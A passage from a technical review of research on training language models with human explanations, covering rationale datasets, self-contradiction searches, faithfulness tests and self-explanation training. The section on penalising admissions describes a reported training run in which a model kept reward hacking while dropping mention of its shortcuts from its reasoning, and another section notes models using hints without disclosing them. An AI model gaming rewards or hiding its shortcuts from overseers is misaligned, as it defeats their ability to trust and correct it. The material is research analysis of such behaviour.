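The comparison with human explanations doesn't show how much the model gained from training on them. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested for that gain by training two nearly identical networks on Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews. Both networks weighted each sentence and then classified the review from the weighted sentences. One learned the weights from the human highlights, and the other only from the positive and negative labels.

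Crowdworkers saw the three sentences that each network weighted most heavily and judged which set better supported the classification. Across the 166 test reviews that both networks classified correctly, they preferred the sentences from the network trained on highlights for 43% and those from the other network for 20%, and found no difference for 36%. In one positive review, the sentences from the network trained on highlights included one calling the performances "absolutely breathtaking", while those from the other network included one about the limits of New York society.

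The network without highlights was a reasonable baseline, because in a separate comparison workers preferred its sentences to random ones for 57% of reviews and the random ones for 16%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human highlights can make machine highlights more convincing. It doesn't test whether a model can surpass its training data, because workers compared the two networks' highlights with each other and not with the annotator's.

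More convincing explanations may make a model's mistakes harder to notice. On the few reviews that both networks misclassified, the one trained on highlights tended to choose sentences that supported the wrong answer. The other network chose more sentences that supported the right answer, which might have alerted a reader to the mistake.

### Learning from very poor explanations

In *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*, Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) trained models on explanations that were mostly bad. In their task, a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and the model has to explain why. For example, learning that some people are sitting in a conference room makes it more likely that they are having a work meeting.

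The researchers generated the training explanations for this task with several programs, including a T5 model trained on e-SNLI, rather than having people write them. They used another model to keep the 10% that seemed most helpful. Crowdworkers then read samples of the training explanations and of the explanations that a BART model wrote after training, and judged whether they explained the effect of the new fact.

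| Explanations | Explanatory when the fact strengthens the hypothesis | Explanatory when it weakens the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, all sources | 9% | 12% |
| Training data from the e-SNLI model only | 63% | 64% |
| Written by BART after training on all sources | 47% | 33% |
| Written by BART after training on the e-SNLI source only | 51% | 29% |
| Written by BART when it also had to predict the effect | 7% | 1% |

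BART's explanations were much better than its training data on average, but worse than the roughly 7% of that data that came from the e-SNLI model. Even so, most of BART's output followed the e-SNLI model's format, probably because its decoding favoured the most probable sentence, and a template is easier to predict than the more varied text from the other sources. When Brahman and colleagues trained BART only on the e-SNLI model's explanations, it did not match the quality of those explanations. This result shows that a model can filter out much of the noise in its data, but not that it can exceed the best explanations it learned from.

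Even the 47% and 33% overstate how well BART can explain, because its input included whether the fact strengthened or weakened the hypothesis. BART could therefore choose a suitable template and copy parts of the input into it. Almost all the explanations that the raters accepted fit a handful of templates, and 65% of those for strengthening facts had the form "X implies Y". When BART had to predict the effect as well, the raters accepted very few of its explanations.

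### Templates and contradictions

*Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) sorts the 28 common patterns in e-SNLI by label: 13 for entailment, such as "X implies Y", 6 for neutral, such as "not all X are Y", and 9 for contradiction, such as "X is not Y". The best 2018 model learned to write in much the same way. All but 2.6% of its explanations for the test set matched one of the patterns or contained a negation. This figure exaggerates how formulaic the explanations were, since patterns as broad as "X is Y" would match many ordinary sentences.

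An explanation can follow a template and still be good. Given a premise about a female doctor and her assistant and a hypothesis about a man eating a sandwich, the same model wrote "A man is not a woman," which Camburu and colleagues gave full marks. This supports Wiegreffe and Marasović's view that templates can be natural to a task. A templated explanation fails if the model picks the wrong phrases or the wrong relation.

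The model sometimes picked the wrong relation. In one entailment pair, the premise is that three young men in hoods stand facing a camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The model repeated almost the whole premise, added that the men were in camouflage, and wrote that this "does not mean they pose for a picture". This closely follows the "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" formula that the researchers had tried to remove from the dataset.

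Camburu and colleagues also found that the model would use the same two phrases in contradictory explanations. They took one of the model's explanations, such as "Snowboarding is done outside", and made contradictory versions by deleting negations or by moving its key phrases into another label's template. They trained a second network to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, and used it to suggest hypotheses that might lead the model to write one of the contradictory versions. Then they gave each new hypothesis to the original model to see whether it did.

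For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the original hypothesis was "A guy is outside in the snow." The model predicted entailment and explained that snowboarding is done outside. When the hypothesis was changed to "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside." It connected the right phrases both times but used the wrong template the second time. Because this model's label depended entirely on its explanation, the wrong template also led to the wrong label.

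The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers checked a sample of 100 and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic cases, or 4.5% of the size of the test set. Someone reading the model's ordinary output would probably not have noticed the problem, since the researchers found no contradictions among the first 50 explanations in the test set or among the 16 that mentioned snowboarding. The model also handled some reversals well, writing that not all birds are swans for one pair and that a swan is a bird for the other.

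Better models still contradict themselves in their explanations. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) added ways to create contradictions, such as replacing an adjective with its opposite. They tested the smaller version of Narang and colleagues' model, which has about 220 million parameters. The original search took ten days and found contradictions for 2.19% of the e-SNLI test pairs, while the new one took 40 minutes and found them for 12.88%. Any such figure is therefore a minimum, because a better search could find more contradictions.

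Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations are not necessarily more consistent, though their comparisons gave mixed results. On e-SNLI, *NILE* (2020), another system that writes an explanation with each label, wrote slightly better explanations than the smaller T5 model and contradicted itself on only 3.13% of pairs. On CoS-E, the T5 model wrote better explanations than Rajani and colleagues' model but contradicted itself more often (0.95% against 0.42%).

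Adding relevant facts from a database of common-sense knowledge to the input reduced contradictions in every model. But T5's contradiction rate on e-SNLI fell only from 12.88% to 11.45%, so missing facts can explain only a small part of its contradictions on that dataset.

### Learning one person's explanations

A model trained on all annotators' explanations together tends to explain in the most common way. Two projects from 2026 instead trained models to explain as a particular annotator would. They used VariErr NLI, a dataset in which four annotators explained their own labels.

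Chen and colleagues began with small language models from the Qwen and Llama families. As a baseline, they gave a model only an annotator's number and no other information about the person. Their best prompting method added 50 of the annotator's past answers and a summary of how the person tended to label and explain. They also fine-tuned a separate version of the model on each annotator's answers, using 251 to 282 training examples per person.

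Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model what one annotator wrote, but not how it differs from what the others wrote. The researchers therefore added a further stage that compares two people's answers to the same sentence pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [r(target annotator's answer) − r(other annotator's answer)])

Here r is how much this stage has raised the log-probability of an answer, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. Both values of r start at 0, so the loss starts at 0.69. If training raises the target's log-probability by 2 and lowers the other answer's by 3, the loss falls to 0.47. The researchers compared only answers with the same label, so the model had to learn from differences in the explanations.

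They tested the results in two main ways. A classifier estimated, from the average of many generated answers, the probability that they imitated the intended annotator. A large language model also matched each generated answer to the most similar of the four annotators' real answers to the same pair. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The figures below are for the Qwen model.

| Method | Same label as the annotator | Classifier's confidence in the right annotator, many answers | Judge chose the right annotator, one answer |
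|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's number only | 47.2% | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| Summary and 50 past answers | 54.5% | 49.4% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuning and comparison stage | 62.7% | 86.7% | 32.8% |

The fine-tuned models clearly learned something about each annotator, but this was hard to see in any single answer. The judge did only slightly better than guessing, perhaps partly because different annotators often gave similar explanations for the same pair. On a second dataset, where four people decided whether two questions meant the same thing, the judge chose correctly 56% of the time for the full method.

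These results are consistent with the model having learned a person's general habits better than their reasons for particular labels. Many of these habits are stylistic. Fine-tuning brought explanation length, the use of words such as "may" and similar features much closer to the annotator's own. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of each answer's numerical representation that such features could predict, the classifier could still identify the human annotators almost perfectly, but some differences between the generated answers became weaker. The researchers say that their measure reflects both how people interpret a sentence pair and how they write.

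Some evidence suggests that the models learned reasons too. In one pair, the premise is "He's a bad lot" and the hypothesis is that he is dishonest. The annotator had written that bad people can be honest or dishonest. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote that the man could also be a good person, which doesn't address his honesty. After the comparison stage, it wrote that he could be "honest or dishonest". Two people who reviewed 50 samples also ranked the comparison method first, but their criteria included coherence and style as well as reasoning.

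*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) combines a classifier that predicts each annotator's labels with a T5 model that writes the explanations. In one version, the T5 model receives the classifier's predicted probabilities as text, along with details of the annotator such as age and education. In the other, a small network passes the classifier's internal representation directly to the T5 model.

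| System | Label score (F1) | Word overlap with the annotator's explanation | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier, no explanations | 70.5 | – | – |
| Predictions passed as text | 92.3 | 24.5 | 51.0 |
| Internal representation passed directly | 93.9 | 24.0 | 53.4 |

Sarumi and colleagues attribute the rise of more than 20 points in the label score to learning from explanations. This is hard to accept because, by their description, training the T5 model could not affect the classifier in the first version, and in the second they kept the classifier fixed during that training. The baseline score comes from an earlier paper, so some other difference between the experiments may have caused the increase.

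The explanation scores are also difficult to interpret, because the researchers don't report how well a T5 model would do without information about the annotator. The two versions differ by only a few points on a small test set, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference was significant. One generated explanation ended with a list of the classifier's probabilities, which no annotator would have written. The model had copied them from its input.

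The results for individual annotators show that a model can predict someone's labels well without closely reproducing their explanations. The second version had its highest label score, 95.5, for the fourth annotator, but its explanations overlapped least with that person's, at 17.9. Low word overlap could mean that the model gave different reasons or that it phrased the same reasons differently. A better test would sort the generated explanations into the *LiTEx* categories and check how often the model gave the same kind of reason as the annotator.

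## Can human explanations teach a model to report its own reasons?

When people write explanations for a dataset, they explain why the gold label is right. A model's explanation is faithful if it describes what led that model to its answer. The two may coincide, but training a model to write human explanations doesn't test whether they do.

Suppose two models label the swing pair neutral. The comparison model reads both sentences and finds that the premise doesn't establish that the child is a daughter or that the woman is a mother. The keyword model has learned that hypotheses containing "mother" are usually neutral, and ignores the premise when it chooses a label. The keyword model is plausible because SNLI's hypotheses alone are often enough to predict the label.

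Researchers now train both models to write the annotator's explanation, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." This accurately describes how the comparison model reaches its answer, but not how the keyword model does. If both models give the annotator's words the same probabilities, they have the same loss, so training cannot penalise the keyword model for producing an explanation that misdescribes how it works.

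A true explanation of why the keyword model chose the neutral label would be "The hypothesis contains the word 'mother'." No annotator would write this, because it is a bad argument for that label. Training on human explanations therefore makes the model less likely to write it.

If the premise instead said that a young mother was playing with her daughter in a swing, the comparison model would switch to entailment, but the keyword model would still choose neutral, which a reader could not have predicted from its explanation for the original pair.

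Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that researchers cannot write a set of correct answers once and reuse it, because what counts as faithful depends on the model and can change as the model trains. By contrast, the quality of an argument about the swing pair does not depend on which model reads it.

Cheah and colleagues make a similar objection to MARIO, which rewards a model for explanations that let another model predict the gold label. They argue that this favours persuasive explanations and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases. The keyword model would earn the reward by giving the annotator's sentence, but probably not by giving the true explanation.

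Learning to write the annotator's sentence might still change how the keyword model chooses its label. To produce the words "child" and "woman", it has to use the premise, and it could start using the same information for the label, but the training doesn't require this. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) note that a large model could learn to label and to explain equally well without sharing information between the two tasks. Narang and colleagues also acknowledge that training T5 to explain itself doesn't guarantee that its explanations give its actual reasons.

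### Making the explanation part of the cause

The main reply is that researchers can use an explain-then-predict model, in which one network (the writer) produces an explanation and another (the reader) chooses the label from that explanation alone. The reader therefore cannot use the word "mother" in the hypothesis as a shortcut, and whatever leads it to its label must be in the explanation.

This makes the explanation a cause of the label, but not necessarily a true account of the whole decision. The writer could be a keyword model that chooses the "X does not imply Y" template whenever "mother" appears in the hypothesis, then fills in suitable words from the two sentences. The reader could then predict neutral from the words "does not imply", whatever X and Y are. The word "mother" would still determine the label, even though the reader used only the explanation.

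Cheah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, and this example shows that a model can have one without the other. Causal faithfulness requires the answer to depend on the explanation, while explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation to reflect how the model decided. An explain-then-predict model guarantees only causal faithfulness.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also doubted that this design suits free-text explanations. They trained T5-based readers to predict labels from human explanations, first alone and then with the input. They also gave model-written explanations to the explanation-only reader. For CoS-E, every reader received the answer options.

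| Dataset | Human explanation alone | Human explanation and input | Explain-then-predict writer's explanation alone | Self-rationalising model's explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 98.72% | 89.11% | 90.52% |
| CoS-E, smaller version | 84.84% | 90.42% | 53.47% | 62.00% |
| CoS-E, larger version | 68.63% | 80.84% | 45.45% | 53.15% |

On e-SNLI, a model could predict the label from the human explanation alone with 97.67% accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which asked for self-contained explanations. But the accuracy doesn't show that the model followed the arguments, because the wording of most e-SNLI explanations gives away the label.

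On the larger version of CoS-E, adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points, so the explanations often left out something the reader needed. In one example, the question is what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This makes sense alongside the question, but a reader who sees only the explanation and the options has to work out what the question was.

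The model that writes the explanations has a different problem, because it learns from explanations without seeing any labels and can hardly justify an answer before choosing one. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that its explanations identified the gold label less often than those of a self-rationalising model, by about 8 points on both versions of CoS-E. The explain-then-predict model was also less accurate overall, although its two networks together had twice as many parameters.

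The self-rationalising model's advantage is not evidence that its explanations were more faithful. The model outputs the label first, so its explanation can be worded to suit that label, and an explanation that gives away the label would do well in this test. Neither model's explanations helped a reader much when it could also see the input. On the larger version of CoS-E, human explanations raised such a reader's accuracy by 19 points, while the self-rationalising model's explanations lowered it by 6 and the explain-then-predict model's lowered it by nearly 13.

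NILE avoids the writer's difficulty by producing an explanation for every possible label and then choosing a label. This is practical for NLI, which has three labels, but less so for CommonsenseQA, where the options change with each question. NILE's final step also receives the input, so it may choose a label without relying on the explanations.

Another approach is to train a model to depend on its reasoning. Cheah and colleagues describe FRODO, a method by Paul and colleagues that trains one component to prefer valid reasoning to deliberately faulty reasoning, and another to base its answer on the reasoning it receives. Human explanations could supply the valid reasoning. If the second component learned to follow the argument, the human reason would help determine the system's answer. However, the first component might still choose its argument because of a shortcut.

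### Two tests of whether labels and explanations are linked

Self-rationalising models don't even guarantee that the explanation affects the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore tested whether the explanation and label were at least connected inside the model. They trained T5 models with about 220 million parameters on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

One test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numbers that represent each word and checks whether the label and the explanation deteriorate at about the same noise level. It measures how often the label changes and how much the explanation helps another model predict the gold label. If the label becomes unstable while the explanation remains good, the parts of the model that produce them cannot be closely connected.

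On the smaller version of CoS-E, the model's answers and explanations were both stable up to a noise variance of 15 and broke down by 20. At 15, the model still answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and explained that having fun was the only thing people were trying to do. At 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Results were similar on the other two datasets.

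The other test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the same input words matter to both the label and the explanation. The researchers used gradients to rank words by their influence on the explanation, removed the top 10%, 20% or 30%, then retrained the model and measured its label accuracy. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random words, but less than when they removed the words most important to the label. Removing those words also damaged the explanations more than removing random words did. The models passed this test on all three datasets too.

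Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these tests as a necessary check, because a faithful explanation would almost certainly be connected to the label. But the keyword model could pass both tests. It needs the word "mother" both for its shortcut and to write the annotator's sentence, so enough noise to make the word unrecognisable would cause the label and the explanation to fail together. Deleting "mother" would also damage both, so the model would show some agreement between the words important to the label and those important to the explanation. Yet the claim that the model chose neutral because "woman does not imply mother" would still be false.

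The tests can therefore detect a model whose explanations have nothing to do with its labels, but they cannot confirm that the relation stated in an explanation is the one the model used. They also give results for a whole dataset, so a model could pass and still give many false explanations.

### Human highlights and a model's own

Highlights are easier to test for faithfulness, because researchers can delete the marked words. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* compares human highlights with those that four language models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, gave for their own answers. The researchers asked each model to classify a text and, if the answer was correct, to mark the words that supported it. They did not train the models on the human highlights.

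How closely the models matched people depended on the task. Agreement, measured by kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for short English film reviews. For news articles about forced labour, agreement was 0.21–0.48 when the question was whether workers did excessive overtime, but only 0.12–0.17 when the question was whether an employer had abused their vulnerability. Descriptions of overtime usually include words such as "hours" and "day", whereas abuse of vulnerability has no such obvious vocabulary. Agreement was also low for claims about climate change, at 0.12–0.24, but kappa among the three human annotators was only 0.36.

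The researchers then masked the highlighted words in the reviews and the forced labour articles a few at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. The models' own highlights were overall at least as faithful as the human ones, especially for the first 10% of words masked.

The order of masking caused part of the sharp initial fall. The researchers searched each highlight for the words whose removal had the greatest effect and masked those first. When they masked the model's highlighted words in random order, the fall was less sharp. The models had therefore included influential words in their highlights, but had not ranked them.

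Removing the words that people highlighted also reduced the models' confidence, so people and models rely on some of the same words. But the results suggest that highlights shouldn't be graded only by their overlap with human ones. A model that highlights different words from an annotator may be describing its own decision more accurately, and training it to copy the annotator could make its highlights more plausible but less faithful.

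### Using the model's behaviour to write the labels

Researchers can avoid the mismatch by getting explanation labels from the model they want to explain. They change an input, observe whether the model's answer changes, and train the model to report the result. The keyword model and the comparison model would then have different training targets for the swing pair.

For *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka replaced each word of an input with a blank and measured:

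influence of a word = p(model's answer | full input) − p(model's answer | input with the word blanked out)

Suppose the keyword model gives the label "neutral" a probability of 0.90. If removing "mother" lowers this to 0.30 and removing "laughing" lowers it to 0.88, the words' influences are 0.60 and 0.02. The training target is then "mother", whether or not a person would accept it as a reason.

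Doi and colleagues used the most influential word to construct explanations in three styles: naming the word, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the model would give a different answer. They trained two versions of the language model Tulu 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested them on new examples. An explanation counted as faithful if making the corresponding edit changed the model's answer. These are the results for SNLI:

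| Explanation style | 7 billion, before | 7 billion, after | 13 billion, before | 13 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Blank it out | 24.4% | 35.5% | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Replace it | 7.6% | 17.0% | 24.3% | 19.2% |

Across SNLI, a tweet sentiment task and a news topic task, faithfulness improved in 15 of the 18 comparisons. With training on the tasks' gold labels instead, it fell in 12 and rose only slightly in the other 6. The gold-label training contained no human explanations, so this comparison doesn't test their effect.

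The improvement may not come entirely from better explanations. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 81% to between 65% and 70%, depending on the style. A model that has become less confident in its answers may change them more easily when any word is removed. Measuring how often removing a random word changes the answer would help separate this effect from better explanations.

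One-word explanations also suit the keyword model better than the comparison model. The comparison model has two reasons to choose neutral, because the premise establishes neither "mother" nor "daughter". If one word is removed, the other still supports the same answer, so naming "mother" would fail the test even though the word was part of the model's reasoning. This may be one reason even the constructed explanations often failed. For the tweets, the constructed one-word highlights changed the smaller model's answer only 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the highlights it originally gave.

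The training carried over to some other settings. Training the larger model to name influential words in tweets raised its faithfulness by 7.2 percentage points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics. It named words that suited the new task, such as "Iraq" and "Google" for news, whereas for tweets it had mostly named words such as "hate" and "not". The other two styles did not transfer reliably to new tasks. All three styles are much simpler than the annotator's sentence about the swing, which names words and states a relation between them.

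### Can a model describe what happens inside it?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took training labels from both a model's internal activity and its answers. They answered a question about the model by measuring it, then trained a copy of the model to give the same answer in words. The loss is the same as in training on human explanations, but the target comes from an experiment on the model instead of from an annotator's argument.

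Some questions were about what a pattern of internal activity represents. If the pattern is strong for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right description might be "city names". Other questions were about what would happen if the researchers altered the activity. A model normally completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Li and colleagues replaced part of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed, perhaps to "Italy".

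Li and colleagues also tested hints, following Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), in which models relied on hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. The explaining model had to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

The table gives the percentage of completely correct explanations of the language model Qwen3-8B.

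| Model giving the explanation | Altered internal activity | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, not trained to explain | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer would change in about half of cases. The training therefore taught the model to report an influence it had rarely reported before.

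Li and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own workings, because Qwen3-8B learned to explain its own behaviour better than Llama-3.1-8B learned to explain it. But the results with hints have a simpler possible explanation, which requires no information about how the hint affected the original decision. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what the original would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. Llama-3.1-8B would often give a different answer, so its predictions would be worse. The experiments on internal activity are better evidence of privileged access, but Qwen3-8B's advantage there was smaller.

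For describing a model's internal patterns, using a similar model seemed to matter more than using the same one. When explaining Llama-3.1-8B, its predecessor Llama-3-8B matched the reference descriptions about as well (77.0 out of 100) as Llama-3.1-8B itself did (76.2). A much larger Llama model scored 74.1 at best.

The trained copy also describes the original model, which the researchers left unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly self-explanation, since training alters the copy. They recommend checking these explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high, and warn that accurate explanations could lead people to trust a model too much.

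Li and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, reversing the process by training a model to behave as its explanation describes, which would give human explanations a more direct role. If the keyword model's explanation is that a woman need not be a mother, researchers could train it on a version of the premise that does mention a mother and daughter, where the right label is entailment. With enough such examples, the model might have to start comparing the sentences, and the annotator's reason could become the model's actual reason.

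### Rewarding a model for disclosing an influence

Cheah and colleagues tried to improve the explanations that models give alongside ordinary answers. They recorded a model's answer to a question, inserted something into the question, and recorded the new answer. They then defined:

influence (I) = 1 if the answer changed, and 0 if it did not

mention (M) = 1 if the explanation mentioned the inserted text, and 0 if it did not

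faithfulness score = the correlation between I and M across the dataset

In one of the researchers' illustrations, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy because it changed the answer, and should leave it out if the answer had stayed the same.

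Suppose there are 100 questions and the insertion changes the answer to 50 of them. If the model mentions the insertion in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50, the correlation is:

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.60

The first product multiplies the two kinds of correct behaviour, which are mentioning an influence and omitting something that had none. The second multiplies the two kinds of error. A model that always mentions the insertion gets no credit, because a reader can't tell from its mentions which insertions mattered.

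The researchers inserted either a single word (usually an adverb or adjective) or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about social situations and on sentence pairs from e-SNLI, without its human explanations.

The researchers first used supervised training to teach the model to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed its answer. This worked fairly well. The correlation between Qwen3-8B's predictions and the actual influences reached 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for opinions. (For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's text and tables give conflicting figures.) But when asked to explain an answer, these models usually failed to mention the influence and often claimed that the word had not affected them. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence when asked directly without learning to disclose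 it in an explanation.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that earn rewards. For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations of its answer. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the faithfulness score on new questions from the training tasks and on two tasks not used in training.

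| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

If the model mentioned about half of the insertions, a score of 0.664 means that mention and influence matched in about 83% of cases. The improvement on familiar tasks is large. Cheah and colleagues say the ability also generalises well to new tasks, but this is clearly true only of Qwen3-8B with opinions. With random words, neither model scored above 0.1 on the new tasks.

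Training models on one kind of insertion, random words or opinions, did little to help them with the other. The largest effect was a score of 0.178 for Llama-3.1-8B. According to the paper's text, this model was trained on random words and tested on opinions, and Cheah and colleagues take the result as a sign that it had partly learned a general rule about disclosing influences. But the paper's table lists 0.178 for training on opinions and testing on random words, and only 0.057 for the direction described in the text. The case for a general rule is weak until this discrepancy is resolved.

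The reward also checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. In one example, the question is what Remy will want to do after giving hurried directions. A model first chose "give directions in an organized fashion". After the researchers inserted the nonsensical word "tutorially" into that option, the model switched to the option of making sure that the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would be concise "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains "tutorially", but it doesn't say that the word changed the answer, and it argues against the answer the model chose.

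The labels may also have gone out of date during training, because Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential beforehand and did not update the labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels. Explanations also became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence, and they did not measure whether people found the explanations convincing.

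Even a perfect score would cover only the influences that researchers thought to insert. The keyword model could learn to disclose every inserted teacher's opinion and adverb while still explaining the swing pair with the annotator's sentence. Someone would have to suspect that the model relied on the word "mother", and test it, to expose that shortcut.

### Penalising an admission instead of the behaviour

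Training can also make a model less likely to disclose what it is doing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

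If shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it openly mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by how often it used the language of reward hacking would have concluded that its behaviour had improved.

This small run did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline.

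The Google run used a penalty rather than human explanations, so it is not direct evidence about explanation labels. Like the penalty, though, human explanations change which reasons a model is likely to write. The keyword model learns not to report that it relied on "mother" because annotators never give that reason. Testing whether this makes a model leave more of its shortcuts unreported would require a separate experiment that trains one model on human explanations and another only on labels, then compares which shortcuts each one uses and reports.

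## Can explanations written by models replace human ones?

Language models can often replace crowdworkers when researchers need an argument for an answer they already know, but they are much less suitable when the goal is to learn why people chose that answer. Most published comparisons test only the first use, and the earliest involves a model that is now several generations old.

### GPT-3 against the crowdworkers

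*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* compares explanations written by GPT-3, as it was in the summer of 2021, with those in existing datasets. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 questions with gold answers and explanations, followed by a new question and its answer, for which GPT-3 wrote an explanation. Crowdworkers compared this explanation with the one in the dataset and picked the better one or called a tie. Three people judged each of 250 examples per dataset.

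The researchers ran the comparison three times. The first time, the explanations in the prompt came from the dataset, and GPT-3 reproduced its faults, including "rivers flow trough valleys" from CoS-E. The second time, the researchers wrote their own explanations for the 115 example questions. The third time, GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each question and a filter chose one. The table shows the percentage of judgements that favoured the crowdworkers, then the percentage that favoured GPT-3. The rest were ties.

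| Dataset | Crowd explanations in the prompt | Researchers' explanations in the prompt | Researchers' explanations and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 20.3 / 44.8 | 7.2 / 78.9 | 2.9 / 93.5 |
| ECQA | 52.7 / 34.4 | 44.5 / 45.7 | 19.9 / 70.1 |
| e-SNLI | 63.6 / 24.8 | 49.6 / 40.7 | 49.9 / 43.2 |

Beating CoS-E proves little because its explanations are so poor. The final ECQA result is more impressive, but the judges hardly agreed beyond chance (alpha = 0.05). On e-SNLI, the crowdworkers stayed ahead throughout. The gains in the middle column came from human work, since the only change was that someone had written 115 better examples.

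One question is about the result of applying for a job. The ECQA annotator explained that an application leads to an interview, which leads to employment. GPT-3 wrote that applying "can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome". Two of three judges preferred GPT-3's version, although it restates the answer and adds only that the outcome is positive.

When people rated explanations one at a time, they rated GPT-3's as more grammatical than the crowdworkers', but as adding less new information than the crowdworkers' explanations in ECQA and e-SNLI. Whether people found an explanation acceptable correlated most with its grammar (0.31) and hardly at all with whether it added new information (0.05). Studies of which explanations people prefer may therefore measure how well an explanation is written more than how good its reasons are.

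The filter was a smaller language model trained on people's yes-or-no judgements. All three judges accepted GPT-3's most predictable explanation for 46% of the commonsense questions and 32% of the NLI pairs. When GPT-3 wrote four more explanations for each, all three judges accepted at least one of the five for 80% of the questions and 51% of the pairs. The filter picked such an explanation for 60% of the questions and 39% of the pairs, compared with 52% and 32% when the explanation was chosen by GPT-3's own probabilities. A version trained on about 5,000 single judgements did nearly as well, which saved time because people can judge explanations faster than they can write them.

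### Newer models and two ways of using their explanations

*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) compared human explanations with ones written by four newer models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. The comparison used 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims from HealthFC, a dataset whose explanations summarise the medical evidence. Four small classifiers, including BERT, received explanations in both training and testing, while three large language models received them only in the prompt. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation.

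| Classifiers and dataset | Human explanations | Model explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Small, trained; e-SNLI | +29.0 | +8.3 to +19.4 |
| Small, trained; HealthFC | +2.7 | +3.7 to +7.0 |
| Large, prompted; e-SNLI | +15.5 | −15.5 to −7.1 |
| Large, prompted; HealthFC | −9.0 | −7.6 to +5.2 |

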